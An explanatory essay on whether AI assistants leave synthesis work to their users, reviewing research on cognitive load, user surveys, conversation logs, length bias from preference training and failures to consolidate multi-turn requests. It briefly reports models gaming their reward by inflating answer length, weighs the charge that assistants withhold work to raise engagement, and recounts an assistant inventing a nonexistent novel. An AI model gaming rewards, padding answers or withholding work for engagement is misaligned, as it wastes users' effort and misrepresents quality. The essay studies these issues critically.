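# Do AI assistants leave the work of synthesis to their users?

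## What synthesis work is and how it moves between user and assistant

AI assistants are computer programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that respond to requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. People use assistants to look things up, draft documents, analyse data, write software and think through decisions, handing over work they would otherwise do in their heads or on paper.

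Some synthesis work can return to users, such as condensing a long answer before acting on it, merging a week of separate replies into one plan, and checking the claims that matter. One criticism is that assistants leave users work the assistants could have done, that they do so in pursuit of engagement, and that users rarely notice. This criticism combines a question about what assistants do with questions about motive, user effort and harm, and it is hard to judge without separating them.

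### Offloading and load

Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that the task takes less thought. Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Many writers now use the term for any outside aid that makes a task less mentally demanding. Sendfull's *Cognitive Offloading to AI* (2026), a newsletter article on design, includes grocery lists and calculators. An AI assistant plainly fits this broader meaning too.

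Offloading has a price as well as a benefit. It makes sense when doing the work internally costs more than using the outside help, and with an assistant the outside help includes some labour of the user's own. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, split the time for an AI-assisted task into three parts:

t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R

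Here t_P is the time a person spends writing the prompt, t_M is the time the model takes to generate its reply, and t_R is the time the person spends reading and processing that reply. In their experiment, 836 US adults did short tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model took 2.89 seconds on average, so almost all the time was the user's. On tasks of information processing and synthesis, people spent 33.4 seconds longer writing the prompt than reading and processing the reply. On one logic problem, they spent 113.9 seconds longer on the reply than on the prompt, and finished nearly two minutes later than people who had no assistant. Yu and colleagues point to replies that were verbose and hard to understand. The tasks were small, such as naming Olympic medallists, and most exchanges ended after one turn, so the experiment shows where users spend time when they offload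 work, but not how much time they would spend in a week of real work.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Working memory can hold only a few new items, and only briefly, but these limits almost disappear for material the person already knows well. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish two sources of load. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the person knows. For example, a long English word is a single item to a fluent reader but many separate shapes to a beginner. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented and what that presentation makes the reader do. A better layout can remove extraneous load, but intrinsic load changes only if the person learns more or the task changes.

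Two classroom findings from this tradition apply directly to chat. When a geometry diagram is separate from the statements explaining it, students must hold both in mind and connect them, which hampers learning. Putting the statements into the diagram removes the problem. When a diagram of blood flow can be understood on its own, adding text with the same content makes learning worse, because students spend effort finding out that the two match. A person with four overlapping replies on one subject has to do both kinds of extra work, connecting the replies and finding out where they repeat each other.

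Extending this from teaching materials to conversation requires separate evidence. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 finance professionals a complex company valuation to do with GPT-4o and estimated intrinsic and extraneous load from the transcripts. Using more AI-generated content was associated with better work (a coefficient of about 0.32 to 0.35). Extraneous load was associated with worse work (about −0.47 to −0.49), with a coefficient roughly three times the size of that for intrinsic load. The strongest predictor of decline was the model switching the conversation to another part of the task. So a conversation can provide useful content while its clutter makes the work worse. However, the load scores are estimates and the results are associations, so people who were already struggling may have produced the messier conversations.

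### The steps of synthesis work

Synthesis work means selecting, condensing, reconciling and combining information into something a person can use or decide on. The core of this definition comes from research on writing. *A SOAR-Fired Method for Teaching Synthesis Writing* (Luo and Kiewra, 2019) adopts an older account in which a writer selects information from several texts, organizes it and connects it. Condensing and reconciling deserve their own names because chat replies run long and may contradict each other.

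Suppose the manager of a small firm spends a week asking an assistant about three payroll suppliers. By Friday the conversation holds a dozen replies. The manager then has to:

- select what bears on the choice (price, contract length, cover for part-time staff) and drop the rest
- condense three paragraphs on contract terms to a line or two
- reconcile Monday's price for one supplier with the different price in Thursday's reply
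- combine what is left into one comparison
- decide which supplier to hire.

Consolidation is the part of synthesis that merges material from several replies, drafts or sources into one current version. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), a paper on academic search, places it at the point where people move from collected evidence to a structured interpretation. Handing consolidation to an AI can save people from having to find, reread and reassemble old material, but it is less clear whether they learn as much as they would by doing it themselves.

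A text can also look finished when its synthesis is incomplete. Luo and Kiewra describe student essays that summarize each source without comparing them, essays that report everything in no particular order, and essays that rely on one source and add scraps from the others. A reply with a tidy paragraph on each payroll supplier is the first kind. It selects and organizes the information, but the manager still has to compare the suppliers.

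People often skip that step when nobody prompts them. Luo and Kiewra had college students write an essay comparing four types of creativity. Of those who worked without aids, 13% organized the essay by points of comparison, compared with 63% of those who got a ready-made matrix, a list of prompts and a checklist. If users of assistants are like these students, they may not make the comparisons that an assistant leaves out.

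Deciding is a different kind of work from the other steps. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists four stages of automation from earlier engineering research: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Selecting, condensing, reconciling and combining all fall under analysis, and a person can hand over the analysis while keeping the choice. A person who keeps the choice may still have a little or a lot of processing to do. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty, such as repeated prompts and requests for clarification, in more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health. People who were trying to learn something showed more of these signs, although they were delegating relatively little judgement.

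### Done, converted or left undone

A piece of synthesis work that somebody brings to an assistant can end in one of three ways.

The assistant may do the synthesis. The manager asks for a comparison, gets one page with current prices and a recommendation, reads it and picks a supplier.

The assistant may convert the work of synthesis into the work of checking. The manager no longer has to compose the page, but cannot tell whether its prices are right and looks them up on the suppliers' websites. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Checking takes time, attention and motivation, which together make up the verification burden. An assistant cannot remove all of this burden, because its own assurance that a price is correct is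 in doubt, but it can shorten the checking by showing where the price came from.

Or the assistant may leave the work undone even though the conversation already contains everything needed to do it. The two prices for one supplier appear in different replies, the assistant doesn't connect them, and the manager sorts them out by hand in a spreadsheet.

The criticism fully fits only synthesis that the assistant could have done but left undone. This means that the material was within the assistant's reach, the task was within its ability, and doing it would have served what the user was trying to achieve. Real cases tend to meet some of these conditions better than others. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reports that user-experience practitioners compare several AI responses to find what they have in common, and proposes a system that would extract the common content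 for them. A language model is well able to compare texts. But some of the responses would come from different AIs, and one company's assistant does not normally see another's replies unless the user pastes them in. Some of the work therefore arises because the products are separate, rather than because any one assistant left it undone.

What the assistant does can also fail to match the user's purpose. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) follows data workers as they turn long ChatGPT sessions into summaries for others. Some wanted the final say over what went into a summary, especially when the stakes were high, and some wanted AI to save them time or produce drafts without taking control. For these people, an assistant leaves work undone if it never offers a draft, but not if it leaves them the final edit.

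### The claim in six premises

With these terms the criticism breaks into six premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **Assistants leave users synthesis work that they could have done.** This is a matter of frequency, since an occasional unmerged reply proves little. Surveys of knowledge workers and logs of real conversations are the places to look.
2. **Engagement incentives cause this.** Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by turns, minutes or return visits. It is not enough that a company might gain from longer conversations. The incentive has to reach the model's behaviour somehow, through its training or the design of the product.
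3. **The work left over is costly.** The cost may be time, mental effort or a worse result. The finance study bears on this, with the reservations above.
4. **Users do not notice the cost.** Showing this takes two measurements, one of what people believe they spent and one of what they did spend.
5. **The work left over weakens oversight.** Oversight is a person's ability to notice errors in AI work and to correct, reject or stop it.
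6. **The work left over changes users' skill.** The premise gives no direction, and skill could grow or fade.

Some of the premises could be false without undermining the rest. Assistants might leave work undone for reasons unrelated to engagement, and the burden on users would be the same. But if assistants seldom leave work undone, most of the claim fails, because the rest of it concerns the cause or effects of that work. There is also some tension within the claim, because doing the work by hand could be good for oversight and skill. A manager who spends an afternoon merging a dozen replies has to read them, and may catch a wrong price that a polished one-page comparison would have hidden.

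### Three hard examples

A user tells an assistant their budget, says they edit video and travel a lot, and asks which laptop to buy. The assistant describes ten. Whether a list like this leaves the synthesis to the user depends on how much work it takes to choose from it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it intends its Claude models to have, points out that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. Picking one word from five takes a second, so the list helps. Picking one laptop from ten means comparing weight, price, screen and battery life across ten descriptions, which is the work the user asked the assistant to do and gave it the budget and purpose to do.

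The verdict is less harsh if the user gave neither a budget nor a purpose. The assistant could still ask for them, or name one machine and state its assumptions. If the choice depends on something like how a keyboard feels, the assistant could fairly stop at two or three candidates and a sentence on how they differ.

A history student asks a tutoring assistant to summarize a chapter. The assistant instead asks for three sentences in the student's own words and then comments on them. It could have produced the summary in seconds, so the conditions of reach and ability are met. But the condition about purpose fails, because the student is there to learn and a finished summary would take away the exercise.

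Teachers deliberately left work for students to finish long before AI. Sweller and colleagues describe completion problems, in which beginning programmers write the missing part of a program and are given more to write as they improve. Students have to understand a partial solution to finish it, whereas they can skim a full one without taking it in. Shneiderman similarly notes that people want mastery in piano playing and baking, where "the goal is in the doing". Sendfull recounts a randomized study of nearly 1,000 high school students in which those who practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 chat did 17% worse than students without AI once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed this disadvantage.

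So the tutor has not left its own work undone, but this excuse covers only the summary. If the student has to search through five earlier replies to find out what the assignment is, that effort teaches no history, and the assistant should have spared them the search. An assistant that made the same request for three sentences to an office worker with a meeting in ten minutes would clearly fail to help.

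**Some treatment choices depend on the patient's values.** Suppose a patient asks an assistant which of two treatments to have, when one offers a better chance of a longer life and the other is milder and has fewer side effects. The assistant can select the studies that apply to this patient, summarize them, explain why two of them give different survival figures, and compare the treatments. If it returns only a long page on each treatment, it has left its own work undone, as in the laptop example.

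The decision itself should stay with the patient. One reason is that the assistant does not know how this patient weighs an extra year against months of nausea, though it can ask, and it can show which treatment each answer would favour. Even if the patient answered every question fully, the choice would still be the patient's to make, because it concerns their own body and life. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right "to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". In an earlier version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI wanted them to help users "make their own best decisions". Under both principles, the assistant should still do the analysis. A patient can hand over nearly all of the selecting, condensing, reconciling and combining and still keep the whole decision, so an assistant that hands back only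 the decision has done its share of the work.

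## What users report and what conversation logs show

User reports and conversation logs both offer evidence of how often assistants leave users with more to do than make the decision. When researchers ask about effort, people mostly say that AI reduces it, including for synthesis. Researchers have also searched conversation logs for signs that an answer was inadequate, and found more of them in research and comparison, the tasks that need the most synthesis.

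### What knowledge workers say about their effort

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT. Each described three tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. The examples ranged from a teacher making a picture for a lesson on hand washing to a lawyer searching for laws relevant to a case.

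For each task, participants rated how much effort six kinds of thinking took compared with doing the same task without AI, on a five-point scale from much less to much more. They could skip any kind that did not apply. The six kinds are from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. Synthesis work spans two of them, because the taxonomy puts summarizing and organizing under comprehension and uses "synthesis" for putting parts together to form a whole.

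| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (recalling facts) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Comprehension (organizing, summarizing) | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Application (solving a problem) | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Analysis (breaking a problem down) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Synthesis (putting parts together) | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation (judging quality) | 55% | 29% | 16% |

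Participants reported less effort on synthesis in three quarters of the examples and more in one out of twenty, which counts against the premise that assistants leave this work to users. They reported extra effort on evaluation three times as often as on synthesis, so the work AI adds tends to be judging results.

However, the survey compares using AI with not using it, whereas the premise is that assistants do less synthesis than they could. Suppose that comparing the payroll suppliers would take the manager six hours alone, and two hours with an assistant that never merges its answers. The manager would truthfully report much less effort, even if the assistant could have cut the two hours to twenty minutes by merging the answers itself. So the 5% who reported more effort on synthesis is not an estimate of how often assistants leave it undone, and the true figure could be much higher.

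Participants also explained in their own words where their effort went. Lee and colleagues found that it had moved in three ways:

- from gathering information to verifying it
- from solving a problem to integrating the AI's answer into the task
- from doing the task to stewardship of it, which means telling the AI what is wanted, steering it, judging the result and remaining accountable for it.

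The 319 participants mentioned saved effort more often than extra effort. Of these, 129 said AI saved them effort by producing drafts, code or replies, and 111 said it saved them effort in finding information. By comparison, 56 mentioned extra effort because the answer might be wrong, 48 because they had to keep steering the AI, and 19 because they had to fit its answer to their task.

Some of this integrating and steering is clearly synthesis. When an auditor asked ChatGPT to help summarize her past work for a résumé, some of the material did not apply to her role or country, so she had to select what did. Someone studying with Microsoft's Copilot had to keep the conversation on track because inconsistencies grew over time. A programmer spent more effort fitting generated code into existing code than writing the code by hand would have taken.

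It is harder to say which of these the assistant could have prevented. ChatGPT cannot select by country if the user hasn't named one, though it can ask. But it already has the information it needs to catch an inconsistency between two of its own replies, because both are in the conversation.

The reports of reduced effort may also be misleading. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort overall with less effort spent on critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the answer. People also save effort when they accept a summary without reading it closely. Participants who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less effort, and this association was about twice as strong for evaluation as for synthesis. They may have trusted the AI where it deserved trust, or checked less than they should have. People may also misjudge how much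 effort they made.

The survey's recruitment probably makes the results look more favorable as well. Everyone in the survey used AI at work every week, so it excluded people who had tried an assistant and given it up because it made more work than it saved. Participants were also young, with 72% under 35.

### Engineers who answer for the result

Users' reports are less favourable when they have to vouch for what the AI produces. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company about a year after it began introducing AI tools. The company builds systems for public health, government administration and taxation, where a failure can have legal or safety consequences.

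All ten software engineers in the group expressed anxiety about being accountable for AI output, and seven described a heavier cognitive load, compared with only one of the eleven managers, architects and testers. A senior engineer said AI had not eased his load, explaining, "I need to look through the result line by line". He also felt he had to do more because AI made it possible to do more. Another engineer said the work would go much faster if engineers were not responsible for the code.

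Most of this burden comes from checking. Even if the assistant delivered complete, well-organized code with nothing left to merge, an engineer at this company would still have to review it before it went into a tax system. The engineer reviews code instead of writing it, but remains accountable for the result.

The same senior engineer also said AI eased his workload by "summarizing large files faster than humanly possible". So AI did some of his summarizing, but he had more to review. This matches the survey, in which people more often said AI reduced the work of synthesis than the work of evaluation.

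The interviews show how accountable work can feel, but not how common the experience is. All participants were volunteers from one company, recruited through the director of its AI programme. The counts record only whether a person mentioned a burden at least once, so they don't measure how many hours it took. Company policy may have added to the strain. Staff assessed themselves against a scale of AI "maturity", the rules on permitted use were still incomplete, and some people did not know what they were allowed to do.

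### Signs of difficulty in 84,000 conversations

Conversation logs do not depend on anyone's memory or mood. Wang and colleagues studied finance and health conversations from July to October 2025, using chat histories that US users agreed to share for payment. About 43,100 conversations concerned finance and 41,500 concerned health. More than 95% were with ChatGPT and the rest were with Gemini.

The study used two signs of difficulty, repeated prompts and requests to clarify the assistant's answer. A program counted a message as a repeat if its wording was similar enough to any of the user's earlier messages in the conversation (at least 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1). To find the clarification requests, the researchers trained a small language model on messages they had labelled by hand. The model separated requests such as "I don't get your answer" from questions about the subject itself,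 such as what a financial term means.

They then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event vary with each factor when the others are held constant. The factors included the user's goal, the topic, the product, the length and readability of the user's prompts, and several features of the answers. The researchers measured the answers only up to the point where the difficulty appeared, so that they would not mistake an assistant's attempts to repair a misunderstanding for its cause.

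An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the odds are twice as high. This is slightly less than twice the chance. If 10 in 100 conversations would normally contain a repeated prompt, doubling the odds raises that to about 18 in 100. The odds ratios below compare conversations that had each of five kinds of goal with conversations that did not. An asterisk marks a figure that is not clearly different from 1.

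| User's goal | Repeated prompts, finance | Repeated prompts, health | Requests to clarify, finance | Requests to clarify, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 1.22* |
| Comparing or optimizing options | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.81 | 0.90* |
| Analysing one's own finances or health data | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 2.01 |
| Learning about the subject | 1.80 | 0.99* | 2.57 | 1.31 |
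| Looking up a simple fact | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Research, comparison and analysis all require someone to select, reconcile and combine information. People repeated themselves more often when they wanted this kind of help than when they only wanted a fact, as one would expect if assistants left synthesis unfinished.

But we would also expect this if research were simply harder, for the assistant as well as the user. Research conversations probably also contain more messages, and each additional message is another chance to repeat an earlier one. The regression adjusts for the length of the prompts but not their number, so some of the doubled odds for complex financial research may reflect longer conversations.

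Some repeats are not signs of difficulty. Someone who asks about the side effects of ibuprofen and then asks the same question about naproxen is exploring, but the two messages share so much wording that the program would very likely count the second as a repeat. Even a genuine repeat shows only that the earlier answer did not settle the question. The answer may have left the synthesis to the user by describing ten options without comparing them, but it may instead have contained a wrong figure or missed the point of the question.

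The same study tested whether long answers are the problem and found that people repeated themselves less often after longer answers. In both finance and health, each extra word in the average answer went with about 0.3% lower odds of repetition, or roughly a quarter lower for an extra hundred words. A longer answer may cover more of what the person wanted to know.

Length mattered more in combination with other features. In short answers, a varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated prompts. This association weakened as answers grew longer, and in finance it had disappeared by about 600 words. Longer financial answers were associated with fewer requests for clarification when the writing was loose, with few nouns, verbs and adjectives for each connecting word, but with more requests when it was dense.

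Formatting also had mixed results. Heavier use of lists, headings and bold type was associated with slightly more repeated prompts in both subjects, but in health it was also associated with fewer requests for clarification. So neither "keep it short" nor "use more headings" would be a safe general rule for saving users effort. The data are observational, though, and assistants may well give longer or more heavily formatted answers to particular kinds of question.

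These results also leave out effort that happens outside the conversation. A person who copies the useful third of a long answer into a notebook has condensed it without sending another message. The finding that long answers did not make people ask again more often therefore does not show that those answers were easy to use.

The odds of repeated prompts were about four times as high in conversations with Gemini as in conversations with ChatGPT, even after the adjustments. This difference is larger than any that Wang and colleagues found between goals. It does not prove that Gemini gave worse answers, because people chose their own assistant and the difference may come from the product or from who uses it.

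### The missing count

So far the evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. Assistants leave users some integrating and a lot of checking, and users have difficulty more often with tasks that require synthesis. But users also report that assistants do much of the synthesis for them, and none of these studies shows how often an assistant leaves users work it could have done itself.

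A more direct test would count how often people ask an assistant to shorten, summarize or merge its own earlier answers. No published study seems to do this, though several come close.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts users' messages in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages open a conversation and 40% make a new request. Another 27% ask again for something the assistant has already attempted and give feedback on the attempt, and 5% ask again without feedback. Excluding opening messages, about 43% of users' messages ask for another attempt at the same thing. These include every kind of correction, from requests for a shorter version to complaints about a wrong date.

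Some requests for another version are part of the user's own work. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) found that people who write with AI refine and explore the text rather than passively accept it. Someone who tries three tones for a difficult letter is finding out what they want to say, which the assistant could not have settled in advance.

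*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to counting requests for shorter or longer answers. It uses a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people talked to 21 models, rated the answers and wrote comments after each conversation. Of these participants, 7% asked at least once for shorter or more concise answers, and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones. Participants also tended to rate longer answers higher, and training on ratings can pass that preference on to a model.

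This is weaker evidence against the idea that assistants bury people in text than it first appears, because the median answer in the dataset was only 57 words long, which leaves little to condense. Some answers in the finance conversations of 2025 ran past 600 words. The true shares are probably higher, because Chen and colleagues found the requests with a set of wording rules, and a check by an independent coder suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of them. People addressed the comments to researchers after the conversation had ended, so the comments show what people would have liked, not what they asked the assistant to do.

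People evidently differ in how long they want answers to be. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated answers in other conversations, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The same answer may leave one person with condensing to do and another wanting more detail, so no single default length will suit everyone.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, examined a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 US undergraduates, totaling 10,536 messages. Of these, 66 requests, or about 0.6% of the messages, contained the word "summarize". This figure can't serve as the missing count because it omits requests like "make it shorter" and includes requests to summarize a pasted article.

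The histories also suggest that requests to merge earlier answers may be rare partly because short conversations leave little to merge. In the most common type of use, students looked something up or had something written, and the exchange usually ended after one or two turns. In a much longer conversation, one student gave ChatGPT a paper on hardware security section by section, told it to "just remember everything" for the questions to come, and continued for 71 turns. This student had asked ChatGPT to keep track of everything from the start, and so had less reason to ask for a merged version later.

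Other students left without complaining. One wanted recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT described in detail a novel it had made up. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT could only suggest bookstores and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and stopped. A study that counts complaints or repeated requests would miss this failure.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether computer models could tell from a user's next message that the previous answer had dissatisfied them. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The best model that saw only the next message scored 33%, on a scale where guessing scores about 18% and perfect detection scores 100%. People often give little sign in writing that an answer has disappointed them.

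In one example from Saito and colleagues, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop that sells Apple Watches, received one, and replied "SHORTER". The repeat detector in the study of 84,000 conversations would have missed this message because it ignored messages with fewer than two meaningful words. It would also have missed "Make that shorter", which repeats none of the original request. So the largest of these studies was not designed to detect the clearest sign that an assistant has left condensing to the user.

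To count such requests well, researchers would have to separate them from other corrections and check whether the assistant already had what it needed to give the shorter or merged version unasked. Even then, the count would mainly capture cases in which the user notices the problem and can fix it with a few words. It would miss the manager who copies a dozen replies into a spreadsheet and spends an afternoon reconciling them, because he makes no request. To count that work, researchers would have to record what people do in their documents and notes as well as what they type to the assistant.

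## Why answers come out long and conversations go unmerged

An assistant can leave synthesis to its users even if nobody at the company that built it wants to prolong conversations. One reason is that a common training method rewards long answers. Another is that language models often fail to combine information given in pieces, so a person who has explained a problem over several messages may have to combine the pieces themselves.

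### How a taste for length becomes a longer answer

Companies usually train a language model on example answers first. Many then use preference training, which moves the model towards answers that human or AI judges prefer in comparisons. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which answer the judge preferred.

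A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as closely as possible.

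Suppose judges see many pairs of equally good answers about payroll suppliers, one of 100 words and one of 200, and pick the longer one 60% of the time. The formula fits these choices when the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the shorter one, so the reward model learns to add that much for the extra 100 words.

Next, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant can move from its original behaviour, so training maximizes

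score − λ × (distance from the original model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this trade-off multiplies the original odds of the longer answer by e^(0.41/λ). If λ is 0.2, this comes to about 7.6. An assistant that used to write the long and short answers equally often would then write the long one about 88% of the time, although the judges preferred it only 60% of the time. Singhal and colleagues used a λ of 0.04, at which the best solution would almost never include the short answer, though real training can stop well before that point.

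The same process can reward merging less than length. Suppose an answer that reconciles two conflicting prices is better, but hurried judges prefer it only 55% of the time. The reward model then adds about 0.20 for merging, half of what it adds for an extra hundred words.

The judges may be reasonable to prefer longer answers, since more of the people in Chen and colleagues' study had asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. But one score has to represent many qualities, and length is an easy one for a model to increase. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, lists writing style, particularly length, as the most common target.

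### How strong the effect is

After Singhal and colleagues trained small models on three sets of preferences, answers to general questions grew from an average of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. Answers to technical questions grew from 203 to 257, and replies in dialogues from 59 to 94.

The reward scores rose too. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 53% of the improvement remained for technical questions, 27% for dialogues and only 2% for general questions.

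They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary preference training. The judges may have favored longer answers. But the training changed more than length, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained for length.

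Removing the length bias from the data was difficult. When the researchers balanced the general questions so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. That is little better than guessing, apparently because the model had mostly learned to favor longer answers.

The effect persists in newer models, but at least one of them could be trained to give better answers without making them longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that adjusts the reward for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on a test of chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8.

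Some newer reward models tend to favour short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models chose a correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one. The oldest chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was long, but only about 50% when it was short. The other four did better with short correct solutions (75% to 85%) than with long ones (56% to 71%). A bias against length could also leave people with work, if an assistant learns from it to omit a comparison they need.

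*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tests assistants on prompts for which a brief answer is best. Excess length has risen slightly over time (a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no trend and 1 a perfect one) and differs greatly between models. Some models answer simple factual questions in close to the minimum number of words, but write far too much in reply to a vague message or a request for one line of code.

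Excess length gives people more to condense, though in the study of 84,000 conversations people repeated themselves less often after longer answers. Preference training can also fail to teach consolidation for a reason unrelated to length. In two of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, each pair of answers responds to a single standalone question, so a judge cannot reward an assistant for pointing out that a price mentioned days earlier is out of date.

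### When a request arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well assistants combine information from several messages. They split each of 600 instructions, drawn from six kinds of task, into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

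A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The assistant could reply in any way, and the conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The researchers also gave each assistant the whole instruction at once and, as a check, all the pieces together in one bulleted message. They tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each format.

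Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the cutting itself did little harm. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, show the pattern on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
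|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Solving a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarizing about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The last task is the closest to synthesis work. The assistant has to answer a question from a collection of documents and cite them. Its score for coverage and citation accuracy halved.

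Much of the drop in scores came from inconsistency. The same requirements could lead to a well-merged answer in one run and a useless one in the next. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to propose a complete answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. The models then relied on that answer even when later messages contradicted it, and they neglected messages in the middle of the conversation. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions that the model could later confuse with what the user had said. Writing at length may therefore make a conversation harder to merge.

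Two of the models also did a translation task in which each message added two sentences, and their scores did not fall. The new sentences did not change the earlier translations. The difficulty arises when a new fact can change the whole answer. For example, if the manager mentions on Thursday that three of the staff work part-time, a different payroll supplier may become the best choice.

Repeating the information helped only partly. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four tasks when it had the whole instruction from the start, and 59.1 when the instruction came one piece at a time. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the lower score to 76.6.

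Laban and colleagues therefore advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to tell the assistant, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far", and take the result to a new conversation. They call this cumbersome. The assistant writes the merged version, but the user has to notice the problem, ask for it, check that nothing is missing and start again.

This is strong evidence that assistants don't always consolidate information they already have, even when they can do the task. But the simulated users cooperated and eventually supplied everything, whereas real people may forget a requirement, correct a mistake early or give up. The study also tests only whether an assistant combines what the user has said, not whether it merges its own earlier replies into something the user can read.

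ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, named the study one of its outstanding papers. The announcement describes a "dissonant gap" between the way people use language models and most of the data used to train them.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models still have the problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on four of the six tasks, with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 when it received the instructions whole and 48.5 when it received them in pieces.

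Liu and colleagues argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. They see early guessing as a reasonable response to training that rewards immediate help and discourages evasive replies. If they are right, premature answers are another side effect of preference training, though the study does not test this directly.

They did test a remedy, in which a second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using rules drawn from earlier failures and successes, and the assistant answered that request. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6, recovering a little over half of what it had lost. With GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the score from 53.6 to 73.9, while an ordinary summary of the conversation raised it only to 54.7. So software can do much of the consolidation that Laban and colleagues ask users to arrange, but it has to work out what the user is now asking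 for as well as shorten what they said.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on all six tasks. The average loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o and more than 20 for each of the other two. These losses look much smaller than GPT-5.2's, but the two studies used different mixes of tasks, so the comparison does not show that OpenAI's models improved that much. None of these tests included the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now uses.

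Summarizing was the most stable task in this study, even though GPT-4.1's summary score halved in the original experiment. These results can both hold because Li and colleagues measured losses in points. Summary scores in the original experiment were low to begin with, so GPT-4.1 lost half its score by dropping only 13 points.

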